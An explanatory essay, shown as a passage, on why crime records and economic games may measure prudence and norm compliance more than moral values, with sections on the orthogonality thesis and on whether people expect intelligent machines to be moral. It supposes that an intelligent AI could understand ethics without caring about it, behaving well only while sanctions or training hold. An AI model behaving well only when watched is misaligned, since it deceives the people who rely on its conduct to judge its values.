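# Why behavioural measures of morality may track norm compliance and prudence rather than values

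## How do values, norm compliance and prudence differ as reasons for behaving well?

Moral values are hard to observe, so psychologists, economists and criminologists study them through behavioural proxies, which are observable records or scores that stand in for what a person cares about. Criminologists count arrests and convictions. Economists pay volunteers to play games in which each player can help a partner or take advantage of them. In a one-shot game the players meet only once, so good behaviour brings no later gain. In a repeated game the same partners meet many times, and what a player does now affects what they can gain in later rounds. Survey researchers ask people whether cheating on taxes is ever acceptable, and psychologists score how people reason about invented moral dilemmas.

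People can do well on all of these measures for different reasons. Of two people who never steal, one may refrain because theft hurts the victim and the other because they would lose their job if convicted. A respondent who condemns tax evasion may mean it, or may be giving the answer they expect others to approve of, which survey researchers call socially desirable responding. The difference hardly matters while circumstances stay the same, but it does when somebody uses the results to predict what a person will do with no police around, under different rules, or with far more power.

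### From intelligence to good values

On average, people who score higher on intelligence tests have fewer criminal convictions, and they cooperate more in some experimental games. Some observers conclude that intelligence brings good values, and a few think the same is true of machines.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from history that education both helped people reach their goals and improved those goals. He says it widened people's empathy and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also treats the Second World War as a giant test, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter people. The war is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-preservation alone would have put some of those people on the Allied side. Leo Szilard, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe, all on Aaronson's list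 of Allied scientists, each had at least one Jewish parent and could not have worked safely under the Nazis, whatever their own goals.

According to a reply to the point about education in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, knowledge helps people achieve their existing goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Someone who learns how much a slave suffers may turn against slavery without coming to care more about suffering. Aaronson's history fits this explanation about as well as it fits the idea that learning changes what people ultimately want.

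Crime statistics also fail to separate values from prudence. In online debates about whether intelligence and goals go together in humans, sceptics point out that cleverer people may be better at escaping detection. They also tend to earn more, so they have less need to steal, and they can more often find a complicated legal way out of difficulty. Some sceptics add that general cognitive ability is mostly uncorrelated with personality traits such as compassion. Others reply that the clever children they know are nicer, but schools reward both cleverness and obedience, which makes the two hard to tell apart in a classroom.

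Smarter people commit fewer crimes, and one argument in these debates compares this pattern to one in rockets. Big rockets blow up less often than small ones, but no sensible engineer would conclude that a rocket a hundred times bigger than any before it must be safe. The reply is that the rocket pattern has a known cause, since builders test expensive rockets more thoroughly, while nobody in the exchange had an equally good explanation for the crime pattern. It is fair to ask for one, and finding it is the remaining problem, because whether the crime pattern is evidence about values depends on its cause.

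### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it is the usual answer to people who expect intelligence to bring good values. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is normally not a final goal, because people want it for what it buys (Dung, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, 2024).

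Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. It doesn't include wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way but is wholly indifferent to anything he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

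The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so a correlation among humans cannot refute it. Tall people weigh more than short people on average, but some tall people are thin. Bostrom adds that humans are a poor sample. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to other humans, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. A correlation among humans could reflect shared ancestry, upbringing or institutions, and might not hold for other minds.

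In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other contributors state the thesis as the claim that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. A stronger form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect, and that getting it to work is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason just as well.

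None of this makes it likely that a given intelligent agent has strange or bad goals. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote about logical possibility, but the name "orthogonality thesis" has misled people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers slide from "this combination is possible" to "this combination is fairly likely", and then to "intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated", which is what "orthogonal" suggests to many people who know some statistics. In an informal poll for that essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The poll was tiny and ambiguously worded, and in a differently worded version 10 of 13 picked an option about theoretical possibility. Still, the confusion exists and weakens arguments on both sides. Some people cite crime statistics against the thesis, but Bostrom did not claim that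 intelligence and values are unrelated. Others cite the thesis to dismiss those statistics, although it is compatible with smarter humans having somewhat better values.

A more serious objection is that intelligence and good goals depend on each other. Müller and Cannon, whom Dung discusses, argue that a mind better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at moral thinking, and could see that making paperclips is not worth a lifetime. Dung replies that a mind can understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. Psychopaths may be a human example, and we can at least imagine a professor of moral philosophy who isn't motivated by the conclusions of their own lectures.

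Dung allows that humans may differ from machines here. People sometimes reconsider their deepest goals, whereas engineers commonly train an AI system on a measure of success that they choose separately from its abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the full separation of intelligence and values unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living organisms. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to expect morality, because in that account both knowledge and values serve the organism's own survival and growth, which favours prudence at least as much as kindness.

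### How readily people make the inference

The psychologists Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants from the United Kingdom. In a typical study, participants read that experts had rated a man called Tom, or a machine called OmegaAI, either extremely high or very low in intelligence. They were told to treat the rating as correct, and then said how moral they expected him or it to be. Participants who read about high intelligence expected more morality.

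That result alone could reflect a reasonable inference, because part of being moral is knowing the norms and predicting who will get hurt, and intelligence plausibly helps with both. So in later studies Myers and Everett told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help, to be fair). High intelligence raised expectations of both, with a much larger effect on competence (0.50 on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1) than on motivation (0.16). When participants instead read about one agent before and after a sudden increase in intelligence, expected motivation rose by about 0.56 standard deviations for Tom and 1.07 for the machine, although there is less reason to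 expect such a rise in the machine.

These numbers are limited evidence. Participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except its intelligence, so they had little else to base their answers on. One of the three motivation questions asked about fairness, including whether the agent was motivated to be unbiased and impartial, which a reader could easily take as a question about a machine's accuracy. Participants' views on the danger of smart machines were also mixed. In one study, describing a machine as highly intelligent made no difference to how dangerous it seemed. In another, a leap in intelligence made it seem very slightly less dangerous. When Myers and Everett asked directly what the leap would do, participants expected it to increase both danger and trustworthiness.

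Myers and Everett accept that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality, and that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this agreement to companies' deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a system because it is clever may therefore be roughly right today but badly wrong about a clever system without that training.

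### Gyges' ring and the honest shopkeeper

Philosophers distinguished between motives for good conduct long before anyone ran a survey. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia, usually known as Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust man with one. If he is right, nearly everyone's honesty is prudence, which means behaving well because of foreseen consequences for oneself, such as punishment, lost reputation or lost future gains. The ring removes all sanctions, meaning any penalties for breaking a rule, from a fine or prison to other people's disapproval. Glaucon tells the story as a challenge to Socrates, who answers that a just life is happier even so. Glaucon offers no evidence for his prediction,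 but he describes the right experiment to test it, and modern researchers have run milder versions by letting people break rules in private.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a merchant who charges every customer the same price, so that even a child pays no more than anyone else. This honest service gives no reason to think that the merchant acts from principle, because in a busy market the merchant's own advantage requires fixed prices. The philosopher David Velleman adds another shopkeeper, who would like to shortchange the customers and refrains only because cheating is forbidden. Customers cannot tell the two apart, because both serve them honestly.

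Kant also describes a person so sympathetic by temperament that they enjoy making others happy. Kant denies that this person's kind actions have moral worth, even though most people would call the person good. The actions come from inclination, as actions done for honour do, and inclinations can fade. Kant grants the person's help moral worth only when grief has numbed them to others' troubles and they help anyway, from duty.

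Many readers find that verdict perverse, but the measurement problem doesn't depend on accepting it. Kant's cases clearly separate caring about the people affected, respecting the rule and looking after oneself. Economists call the first social preferences, which means giving weight to what happens to other people when choosing. Respect for rules is a willingness to follow a rule because it is a rule, regardless of penalties, other people's opinions or effects on others. Kant's version is narrower because it covers only laws that a person could will everybody to follow, so a local custom does not qualify just because everyone observes it. Whether respect for rules in the broader sense is itself a moral value is a separate dispute.

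Norm compliance differs from values and prudence because the term describes what a person does and leaves the motive open. It means doing what a group expects and approves, whether that is keeping promises or shunning a neighbour of another religion. People may comply out of respect for the rule, fear of disapproval or, where the norm happens to protect others, concern for those it protects.

Kant also anticipated part of the orthogonality thesis. He writes that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's cool head makes the villain more dangerous.

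### A rule for when people comply

A small formula shows how these motives produce the same conduct and what it takes to separate them. An agent obeys a rule when

w·h + r + δ·p·S ≥ g

where all the gains and losses are in the same units, say pounds, and

- w is the weight the agent puts on other people's welfare (0 for none, 1 for as much as on their own);
- h is the harm to others that obeying avoids;
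- r is respect for the rule;
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 saying how much a later gain or loss counts compared with an immediate one;
- p is the chance of a sanction, as the agent sees it;
- S is the size of the sanction;
- g is what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

The term w·h represents concern for others, and δ·p·S represents prudence. Norm compliance has no term of its own because fear of a group's disapproval is part of S and respect for the group's rule is part of r.

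Kimbrough and Vostroknutov devised a task in 2016 that helps test whether r is needed, since rule-followers might always be thinking of other people or of penalties. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes it, a participant steers a stick figure past five traffic lights, each of which turns red as the figure approaches and green after five seconds, and loses money for every second spent waiting. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) cites the task as a measure of people's preference for following rules in a setting that involves no social interaction or sharing of money. Waiting helps nobody, but a participant might still wait because they think the experimenter would like them to, so the task does not isolate r perfectly, though it comes much closer than a game with a partner does.

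The formula also simplifies by adding the motives together. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), in a survey of theories of compliance, cites work by the economists Bénabou and Tirole showing that material incentives and social norms do not simply add together, and that a weak financial incentive can crowd out a person's own normative motivation. Suppose someone with r = 12 complies when breaking the rule would bring a gain of 10 and no penalty. A small fine then adds 1 to the prudence term. If the fine makes breaking the rule seem like something one can pay for, and r drops to 6, the total falls to 7 and the person starts breaking the rule. The formula can represent this only if r changes when S does. Other people's conduct matters too. *The propensity for disobedience* (2026) models rule-breaking as the joint result of individual incentives, enforcement and social feedback, so that one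 person's choices alter the next person's. The formula describes only a single decision within such a process.

We can apply this to Kant's merchant. A shopkeeper can overcharge a customer who does not know the usual price. The shopkeeper would gain 10 and the customer would lose 8, with a 0.5 chance that word gets out and costs the shop 40 in later trade. The table gives the scores of five shopkeepers, each of whom charges the fair price if their score is at least 10. The "invisible" column sets p, the chance of discovery, to 0, as Gyges' ring would. In the last column p is also 0, but the rule is a bad one, because the local traders have agreed to turn away members of a despised minority. Secretly serving such a customer brings in 10, and turning the customer away does them 8 of harm, so h becomes −8.

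| Shopkeeper | w | r | δ | Ordinary trade | Invisible | Invisible, harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, mildly caring | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 20, obeys | 2, breaks | −2, breaks |
| Impatient, mildly caring | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 8, breaks | 2, breaks | −2, breaks |
| Patient, indifferent to others | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 18, obeys | 0, breaks | 0, breaks |
| Patient, strongly caring | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 30, obeys | 12, obeys | −12, breaks |
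| Patient, respects rules | 0 | 12 | 0.9 | 30, obeys | 12, obeys | 12, obeys |

In ordinary trade, the patient and impatient shopkeepers at the top care equally about customers, and this concern contributes 0.25 × 8 = 2 to each score. Fear of losing trade adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 for the patient shopkeeper, who stays honest, but only 6 for the impatient one, who cheats. Ranking the two by honesty would therefore rank them by patience. The patient shopkeeper who cares nothing for customers still scores 18 and looks like a model trader.

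A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A patient shopkeeper here charges the fair price whether w is 0, 0.25 or 1.5, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these values is 1. An observer would therefore learn nothing about the shopkeeper's concern for customers from a year of honest receipts.

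Intelligence could affect almost any term in the formula. If more intelligent people were also more patient, they would have a higher δ, and so cleaner records, without any difference in what they care about. A better job would raise S, because a conviction would do more damage, and would probably lower g, because a given sum of stolen money would matter less. Learning that overcharging does twice as much harm as he had thought would move the impatient shopkeeper from 8 to 10, just enough to make him honest, with w still at 0.25. Some effects would make conduct worse. If a patient, mildly caring shopkeeper were clever enough to cut the perceived chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.2, he would drop from 20 to 9.2 and start to cheat. So intelligence could correlate with good conduct, positively or negatively, even if it were unrelated to w.

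Making the shopkeepers invisible sorts them better, because prudence no longer contributes anything and only strong concern or strong respect for rules keeps them honest. But a shopkeeper who overcharges when invisible isn't necessarily selfish. One with w = 1, who counts a stranger's loss as heavily as their own, scores 8 and overcharges because the gain of 10 is bigger than the harm. Staying honest from concern alone requires a w of at least 1.25, which is demanding because it means giving a stranger's loss at least 25% more weight than one's own.

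The strongly caring shopkeeper and the respecter of rules still behave identically when invisible, with 12 each. The harmful rule separates them, because the caring one secretly serves the customer and the respecter of rules sends the customer away. But the shopkeeper who cares about nobody also serves the customer, for the money. The test can distinguish kindness from greed only if the sale loses money. If serving the customer costs the shopkeeper 5 instead of earning 10, g becomes −5, and the indifferent shopkeeper, at 0, no longer has a reason to break the rule. The caring one, at −12, still serves the customer.

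## What do crime records show about what people value?

The table recorded each shopkeeper's choice directly. Crime records are less direct, because an offence appears in them only if other people discover it and act on it.

### From temptation to verdict

A young man sees a laptop on an empty café table. Before a court can convict him of theft, he has to be tempted and take it. Someone must then notice the loss and report it, the police must find and arrest him, a prosecutor must bring the case, and the court must believe it.

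Intelligence could matter at each of these steps, even among people who care equally about the laptop's owner. A young man with a good job can buy his own. One who thinks ahead will consider what a conviction would do to his career, and a careful thief will look for cameras first. After an arrest, it helps to tell a consistent story and afford a good lawyer. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, think violent offenders of lower ability are probably easier to identify, and suggest that they may also be more truthful under interrogation. If so, some people have worse records partly because they were more honest with the police, which is a problem for using those records to measure morality.

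Researchers also count offenders at different stages of the legal process. Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, use Norwegian registers and count a man as an offender once the police have arrested and charged him and closed the case as solved, whether or not a court convicts him. They chose charges as a compromise because arrests include more innocent people and convictions miss more guilty ones. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) points out that even some convicted prisoners are innocent, and he suspects that a large share of these have little education.

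### How large the difference is

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared intelligence scores with official crime records for Finnish men born in 1987. The scores came from tests during military service, so the study includes no women. They divided 21,513 men into nine bands of ability. By age 21, men in the lowest three bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the top three. The gap was about as wide on each of the study's other measures of offending, and it was similar for verbal, mathematical and spatial scores. Offending fell fairly steadily from band to band, though the trend curved somewhat at the very bottom and the very top.

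The reported gap is larger in Norway. Among men born between 1977 and 1981, Galloway and Pudney found that the peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the offence. Part of the difference from Finland arises because the Norwegian figures compare the two extreme groups, while the Finnish figures compare the bottom and top three bands. Allowing for parents' education and employment, divorce, bereavement and place of residence reduced the Norwegian gap only slightly.

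These ratios are compatible with the weak correlation usually found between IQ and crime, which *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia entry, puts at about −0.2, with offenders scoring 8 to 10 points lower on average. A correlation of −0.2 means that IQ accounts for about 4% of the variation in crime between people, so IQ is a poor guide to any one man's conduct. But serious convictions are uncommon, and when a risk is small, a modest difference in averages can make it several times higher at one end of the IQ scale than at the other.

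Bright and less bright men also tend to grow up in different homes, and Frisell and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing brothers. They had ability scores and records of violent convictions for 700,514 Swedish men. The coefficient linking ability to conviction was −0.19 per step on a nine-step scale in the whole population and −0.10 between full brothers. Among the full brothers, 6.6% had a violent conviction. For a man with that risk, one step down in ability would raise it to about 9.4% on the population estimate and about 8% on the brothers' estimate.

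Some of that drop is an artefact of errors in the test, which blur differences between brothers more than differences between strangers. Given how reliable the test probably was, Frisell and colleagues would expect a figure between −0.14 and −0.17 even if family background played no part. The remaining drop suggests that something brothers share, perhaps how their parents raised them, contributes to both low scores and violence. Most of the link remains when brothers are compared, but it could still be due to another trait, such as impulsiveness, which runs in families about as strongly as intelligence.

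### Do clever offenders get away with it?

Galloway and Pudney treat the chance that a person appears in the register as the chance of committing a crime multiplied by the chance of detection. If high-scoring Finnish offenders were half as likely to be convicted as low-scoring ones, the 3.6-fold gap in convictions would correspond to a 1.8-fold gap in offending. Differences in detection could explain the whole gap only if low-scoring offenders were 3.6 times as likely to be convicted as high-scoring offenders who had committed the same crimes.

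Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether delinquents have lower measured IQs because the police mainly catch the less intelligent ones. They studied 13-year-olds in the Dunedin Study, which follows a group of New Zealanders from birth, and compared delinquents with a police record to delinquents without one who reported about as much offending of similar seriousness. The group with police records did not have a significantly lower average IQ, and both groups scored significantly below the children with no history of delinquency. Police detection can't explain the low scores of the delinquents who had no record.

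The study is less informative about adults. A 13-year-old has had little practice at concealment and has few chances to commit the kinds of crime where it helps. Coming to the notice of the police also happens well before the interrogations and trials in which Frisell and colleagues suspect ability matters.

Later work used Add Health, a large American survey that has followed teenagers into adulthood. Using the same survey, Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing*, had found that people with lower IQs had more contact with the justice system, from arrest to imprisonment. Yun and Lee (2013), in *IQ and Delinquency*, studied only persistent delinquents and tested whether their verbal IQ predicted the arrests they reported. They also tested whether living in a very poor neighbourhood changed this relationship, which it might if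 the police there arrest people more readily, regardless of how well those people talk.

In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) used the same survey to study offenders who escape arrest. Offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to escape. Differences in detection therefore probably do exaggerate the gap in American arrest records, but a difference in arrests among offenders is no reason to think that the gap in offending is zero.

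### A survey of very bright adults

In *High-IQ Crime*, the criminologist J. C. Oleson describes a postal survey meant to find offenders whom the registers might miss. In it, 465 people with a mean IQ of 148.7 and 756 controls with a mean of 115.4 reported whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, how often and how recently, and whether an arrest or conviction had followed. The offences ranged from drug crimes to white-collar crime and professional misconduct. More of the high-IQ group had offended, and they had done so more often.

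*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) analysed eight of the offences, including robbery, serious assault, kidnapping and homicide. The high-IQ group again reported more offending than the controls, and more arrests, but fewer convictions.

The sampling is too weak to overturn the evidence from the registers. Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from a society for people in the top 0.1% of IQ, from elite universities, and from prisons in the United States and Britain. Including prisoners raises the group's rate of offending by design. People who join high-IQ societies may be odd in other ways, and respondents selected themselves by returning a long questionnaire about their own crimes. The high-IQ survey dates from January 1997 and the control survey from March 2004. The controls had a mean IQ of 115.4, about one standard deviation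 above the population average, so the study compares bright people with extremely bright people and doesn't cover the rest of the range.

The pattern of more arrests and fewer convictions is harder to attribute to sampling, because a group containing prisoners should have many convictions. *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy* (Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin, 2013) describes a similar, older result. In 1977 Widom advertised for adventurous, fearless, self-centred people living in the community. Her volunteers resembled imprisoned psychopaths in many ways, including how often the police had arrested them, but they were more intelligent, better off and had fewer convictions. Neither study can show whether intelligence or money made the difference between arrest and conviction.

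Oleson also interviewed 44 of the respondents. One, a former management consultant, robbed his first bank at 43 after losing his job. He did what he called a feasibility study beforehand. The police caught him at the third bank, which he found "extremely annoying" because he had meant it to be his last. He says nothing about the bank staff in the passage Oleson quotes. This is only one interview, but it shows skilful planning with little sign of concern for anyone else.

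### Prospects and patience

If detection explains only part of the gap, brighter people probably do commit fewer of the crimes in the registers. Galloway and Pudney show how that could happen with no difference in values at all. In their model a teenager weighs a crime now against its effect on adult earnings. Their version allows for people who value an extra pound less as they get richer, and for adults who go on offending. Without those complications, a teenager who cares only about himself steals when

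g > p·F + δ·(a + p·b)

where g is the gain from the theft, p the chance of detection, F the immediate penalty and δ the discount factor. Time spent on crime is time not spent on school, and a is what this costs him in adult earnings even if nobody catches him. A criminal record would cost him a further b.

Galloway and Pudney assume that more able teenagers get more out of schooling, so both a and b are larger for them. Suppose two boys are equally patient (δ = 0.9) and equally indifferent to their victims. Each could gain 10 by stealing the laptop, with a 0.2 chance of detection and a penalty of 10. The more able boy has a = 10 and b = 40, so his expected cost is 18.2 and he doesn't steal it. The other boy has a = 3 and b = 10, so his expected cost is only 6.5 and he does. A criminologist would record the second boy as less honest, although only their prospects differ.

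In the same model, skill at avoiding the police makes crime more tempting, as it did for the shopkeeper who got better at hiding his overcharging. If p fell to 0 for the abler boy, his expected cost would drop to 9 and he would start to steal, but his record would stay clean. Better evasion could therefore shrink or reverse the true gap in offending while widening the recorded gap.

Crime records may also reflect patience. In 1966, schools across the Stockholm area asked their 13-year-olds whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years (about $140 or $1,400 in today's money). Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, linked the records of 13,606 of these children to later offending. Choosing the 900 kronor implies a discount rate of more than 58% a year. Someone that impatient would give a penalty five years away less than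 a tenth of the weight of the same penalty today.

The main analysis covers 6,749 boys, of whom 29.1% had a conviction between the ages of 15 and 31. After allowing for intelligence and parents' education and income, boys who were certain they would wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than boys who were certain they wanted the 900 kronor at once, a difference of about a third of the average rate. Boys who were unsure, or who only leaned towards the quick money, differed little from the patient ones, so the result mostly concerns the small group who were very impatient. Impatience predicted whether a boy would ever offend better than how often. It also predicted trouble recorded by the child welfare authorities, who heard from schools, parents, neighbours and shopkeepers as well as the police, which makes it less likely that impatient boys were simply easier to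 convict.

On a common scale, patience was about a third as strongly associated with crime as intelligence was. Åkerlund and colleagues estimated this by comparing boys of equal intelligence, so how much of the intelligence gap in crime runs through patience also depends on how strongly the two are correlated. If the correlation were 0.3, the part running through patience would be 0.3 × 1/3, or a tenth as large as the rest. A single question about imaginary money is a crude test of patience, and a better one might account for more. Some of patience's own effect seems to come through education, since adjusting for years of schooling cut most of the estimates by about 40%.

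Studies of known offenders are less consistent. In an Australian study included in the review *Value preference in forensic population*, 80 people with recent convictions were less willing to wait for money than 101 university students. An American study in the same review found no such difference between 38 convicted men with antisocial personality disorder and 18 people from the community. Both studies were small, and university students are a poor comparison group because getting into university takes some patience.

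Crime records also reflect people's attitudes to risk. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men* that crime was 8 to 10 percentage points more common among the most risk-tolerant young Danish men than among the most risk-averse. This effect was half the size of the effect of cognitive skills. A man may therefore keep the law because he dislikes taking risks rather than because of his values.

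### Callousness and the type of crime

Psychopathic traits, such as callousness, deceitfulness and fearlessness, come closer to values than patience does. Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin tested whether people with these traits commit less crime if they are more intelligent. They gave 372 American undergraduates a personality questionnaire and a short intelligence test, and asked which of 16 crimes they had committed. Students with more psychopathic traits reported more crimes (a correlation of 0.48). Intelligence had almost no correlation with crime (−0.02) or with psychopathic traits (−0.01), although universities select students partly on ability, which tends to weaken such correlations.

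Wall and colleagues found that psychopathic traits predicted crime less strongly among more intelligent students, particularly those with high verbal scores, but the effects were modest. They ran 12 models without correcting for the number of tests, and in one of them non-verbal intelligence strengthened the link between selfish impulsiveness and crime. Intelligence did not change how well coldheartedness, the trait nearest to a lack of concern for others, predicted offending. If the main result holds up, intelligent people with psychopathic traits commit fewer crimes than others with the same traits, but the result is not evidence that they are kinder.

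Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* reports that Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg found the reverse in 1,354 serious juvenile offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix. Offending at the start of the study was highest among youths with both more psychopathic traits and higher IQs. The two results could both be right, because everyone in the second sample had already committed a serious offence and come before a court. The sample therefore leaves out any clever, callous teenagers who had decided crime wasn't worth the risk or had never been caught.

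The link between intelligence and crime also depends on the kind of crime. Someone who throws a punch in a bar has little time to plan and usually gains nothing, whereas a fraud can take months and requires a position of trust, skill with documents and some idea of what an auditor will check. Intelligence should therefore discourage bar fights but may well help with fraud. Wall and colleagues cite a study of adolescents with severe conduct problems in which those with higher verbal IQs were less prone to impulsive aggression but more prone to premeditated theft. Altikriti (2023), in *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest*, found a similar split in two American samples. Higher ability was associated with fewer arrests through aggressive offending but more through property offending, and combining all offences hid this because the two partly cancelled out. Theft doesn't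 always follow this pattern, since the Norwegian gap was steep for both theft and violence.

Few of these studies cover fraud in much detail. Galloway and Pudney left out economic crimes because there were too few to analyse. Pogge argues that much selfish and damaging conduct in business and politics isn't criminal, and that intelligent people probably do more than their share of it. He gives no figures, but crime registers couldn't disprove his claim because they don't record legal conduct.

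Registers also include conduct that many people would not call immoral. Of the Norwegian men born in 1981, 10.3% had been charged with an alcohol offence by age 23 and 8.7% with a drug offence, compared with 5.8% for violence. Among women, the share with any charge rose from 5.6% of those born in 1977 to 7.8% of those born in 1981. Galloway and Pudney see a change in behavioural norms among young women at that time, and it seems unlikely that women's concern for others fell so much in four years.

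### What self-reports add

In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams accepts that brighter criminals are somewhat better at evading arrest, but argues that brighter people appear less often in crime statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes. The evidence supports him. Galloway and Pudney note that many self-report surveys also find a strong link between lower intelligence and offending, and the undetected delinquents in Dunedin fit the same pattern. Oleson's survey suggests the opposite, but its sample is much worse.

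This is good evidence that the gap in offending isn't all about getting caught, but it reveals little about values. Stewart-Williams suggests that brighter people offend less because they have more self-control, foresee consequences better and have more to gain from a lawful life. In the decision rule for the shopkeepers, these differences would change the terms for patience, sanctions and gain, but not the term for concern for others. A confidential questionnaire can reveal thefts that the police never heard about, but the people answering it still had the police to fear when they decided whether to steal. A boy who left the laptop because he saw a camera will truthfully report that he has never stolen anything.

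Values seem to play some part in crime. According to the University of Zurich, Epper and colleagues measured social preferences alongside risk and patience, using tasks designed to show how altruistic or envious each man was. Claus Thustrup Kreiner, one of the researchers, told the University of Copenhagen (2022) that altruism predicted who committed crime. A clean record is therefore probably weak evidence of concern for others. To show that the IQ gap comes from such concern, researchers would need to find that the gap shrinks among equally altruistic people, or persists where the law cannot punish anyone, as with diplomats' parking violations.

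## What does cooperation in experimental games measure?

People who cheat a partner in a laboratory game face no legal punishment. The experimenter also sets every gain and loss, so researchers know how much a player gave up by behaving well, which they can't learn from a crime register. Economists have used these games to compare more and less intelligent people, and the results depend heavily on whether the players meet again.

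### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick these payoffs, in units worth 0.4 pence each:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 each | player 12, partner 50 |
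| **Player defects** | player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

If the game is one-shot, a player who cares only about money should defect. Defecting earns 50 instead of 48 against a cooperator, and 25 instead of 12 against a defector. Two players who both reason like this get 25 each, though they would have earned 48 each by cooperating.

A player who cares about the partner may prefer to cooperate. Let w again be the weight a player puts on other people's welfare. If the partner cooperates, the player loses 2 by cooperating and the partner gains 36, so cooperating is worthwhile if w is at least 2/36, or about 0.06. If the partner defects, the player loses 13 by cooperating and the partner gains 25, so w has to be at least 0.52.

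When the same partners play again, cooperation can pay without any concern for the partner at all. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player's first defection and then defects for ever. With a discount factor δ, a player who always cooperates earns

48 + 48δ + 48δ² + … = 48/(1 − δ)

and one who defects from the start earns

50 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 48 ≥ 50(1 − δ) + 25δ, which means

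δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

A wholly selfish player therefore has reason to cooperate with such a partner even if the next round counts for only a tenth as much as this one.

In the laboratory, δ is the chance that the computer lets a match continue for another round. Proto and colleagues set it at 0.75 in their main treatment and 0.5 in another, both far above 0.08. But a selfish player can't be sure of having a willing partner, and offering cooperation to someone who always defects loses 13 in the first round. With δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, and cooperating with a willing partner earns 192, compared with 125 for defecting. The gain of 67 is worth the risk if at least 16% of partners are willing. With δ = 0.5, a match lasts two rounds on average, the gain is only 21, and at least 38% of partners have to be willing.

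### Groups of higher and lower scorers

Garett Jones had already found some evidence in 2008 that cleverer groups cooperate more. He compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas run at different universities and found that cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every extra 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But students at different universities also differ in many other ways.

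Proto and colleagues dealt with this by forming the groups themselves. Participants first took Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test that paid a small sum for correct answers. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in a separate session from those who had scored below it. The experimenters did not reveal how they had formed the groups, and only one or two of the roughly 100 participants they questioned afterwards mentioned intelligence. Participants played a series of matches for 30 to 45 minutes, each with a new anonymous partner and each lasting until the computer ended it.

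The main treatment had 130 participants. The two sets of groups cooperated about equally often in the first five matches. Their cooperation rates then diverged, until the higher scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%.

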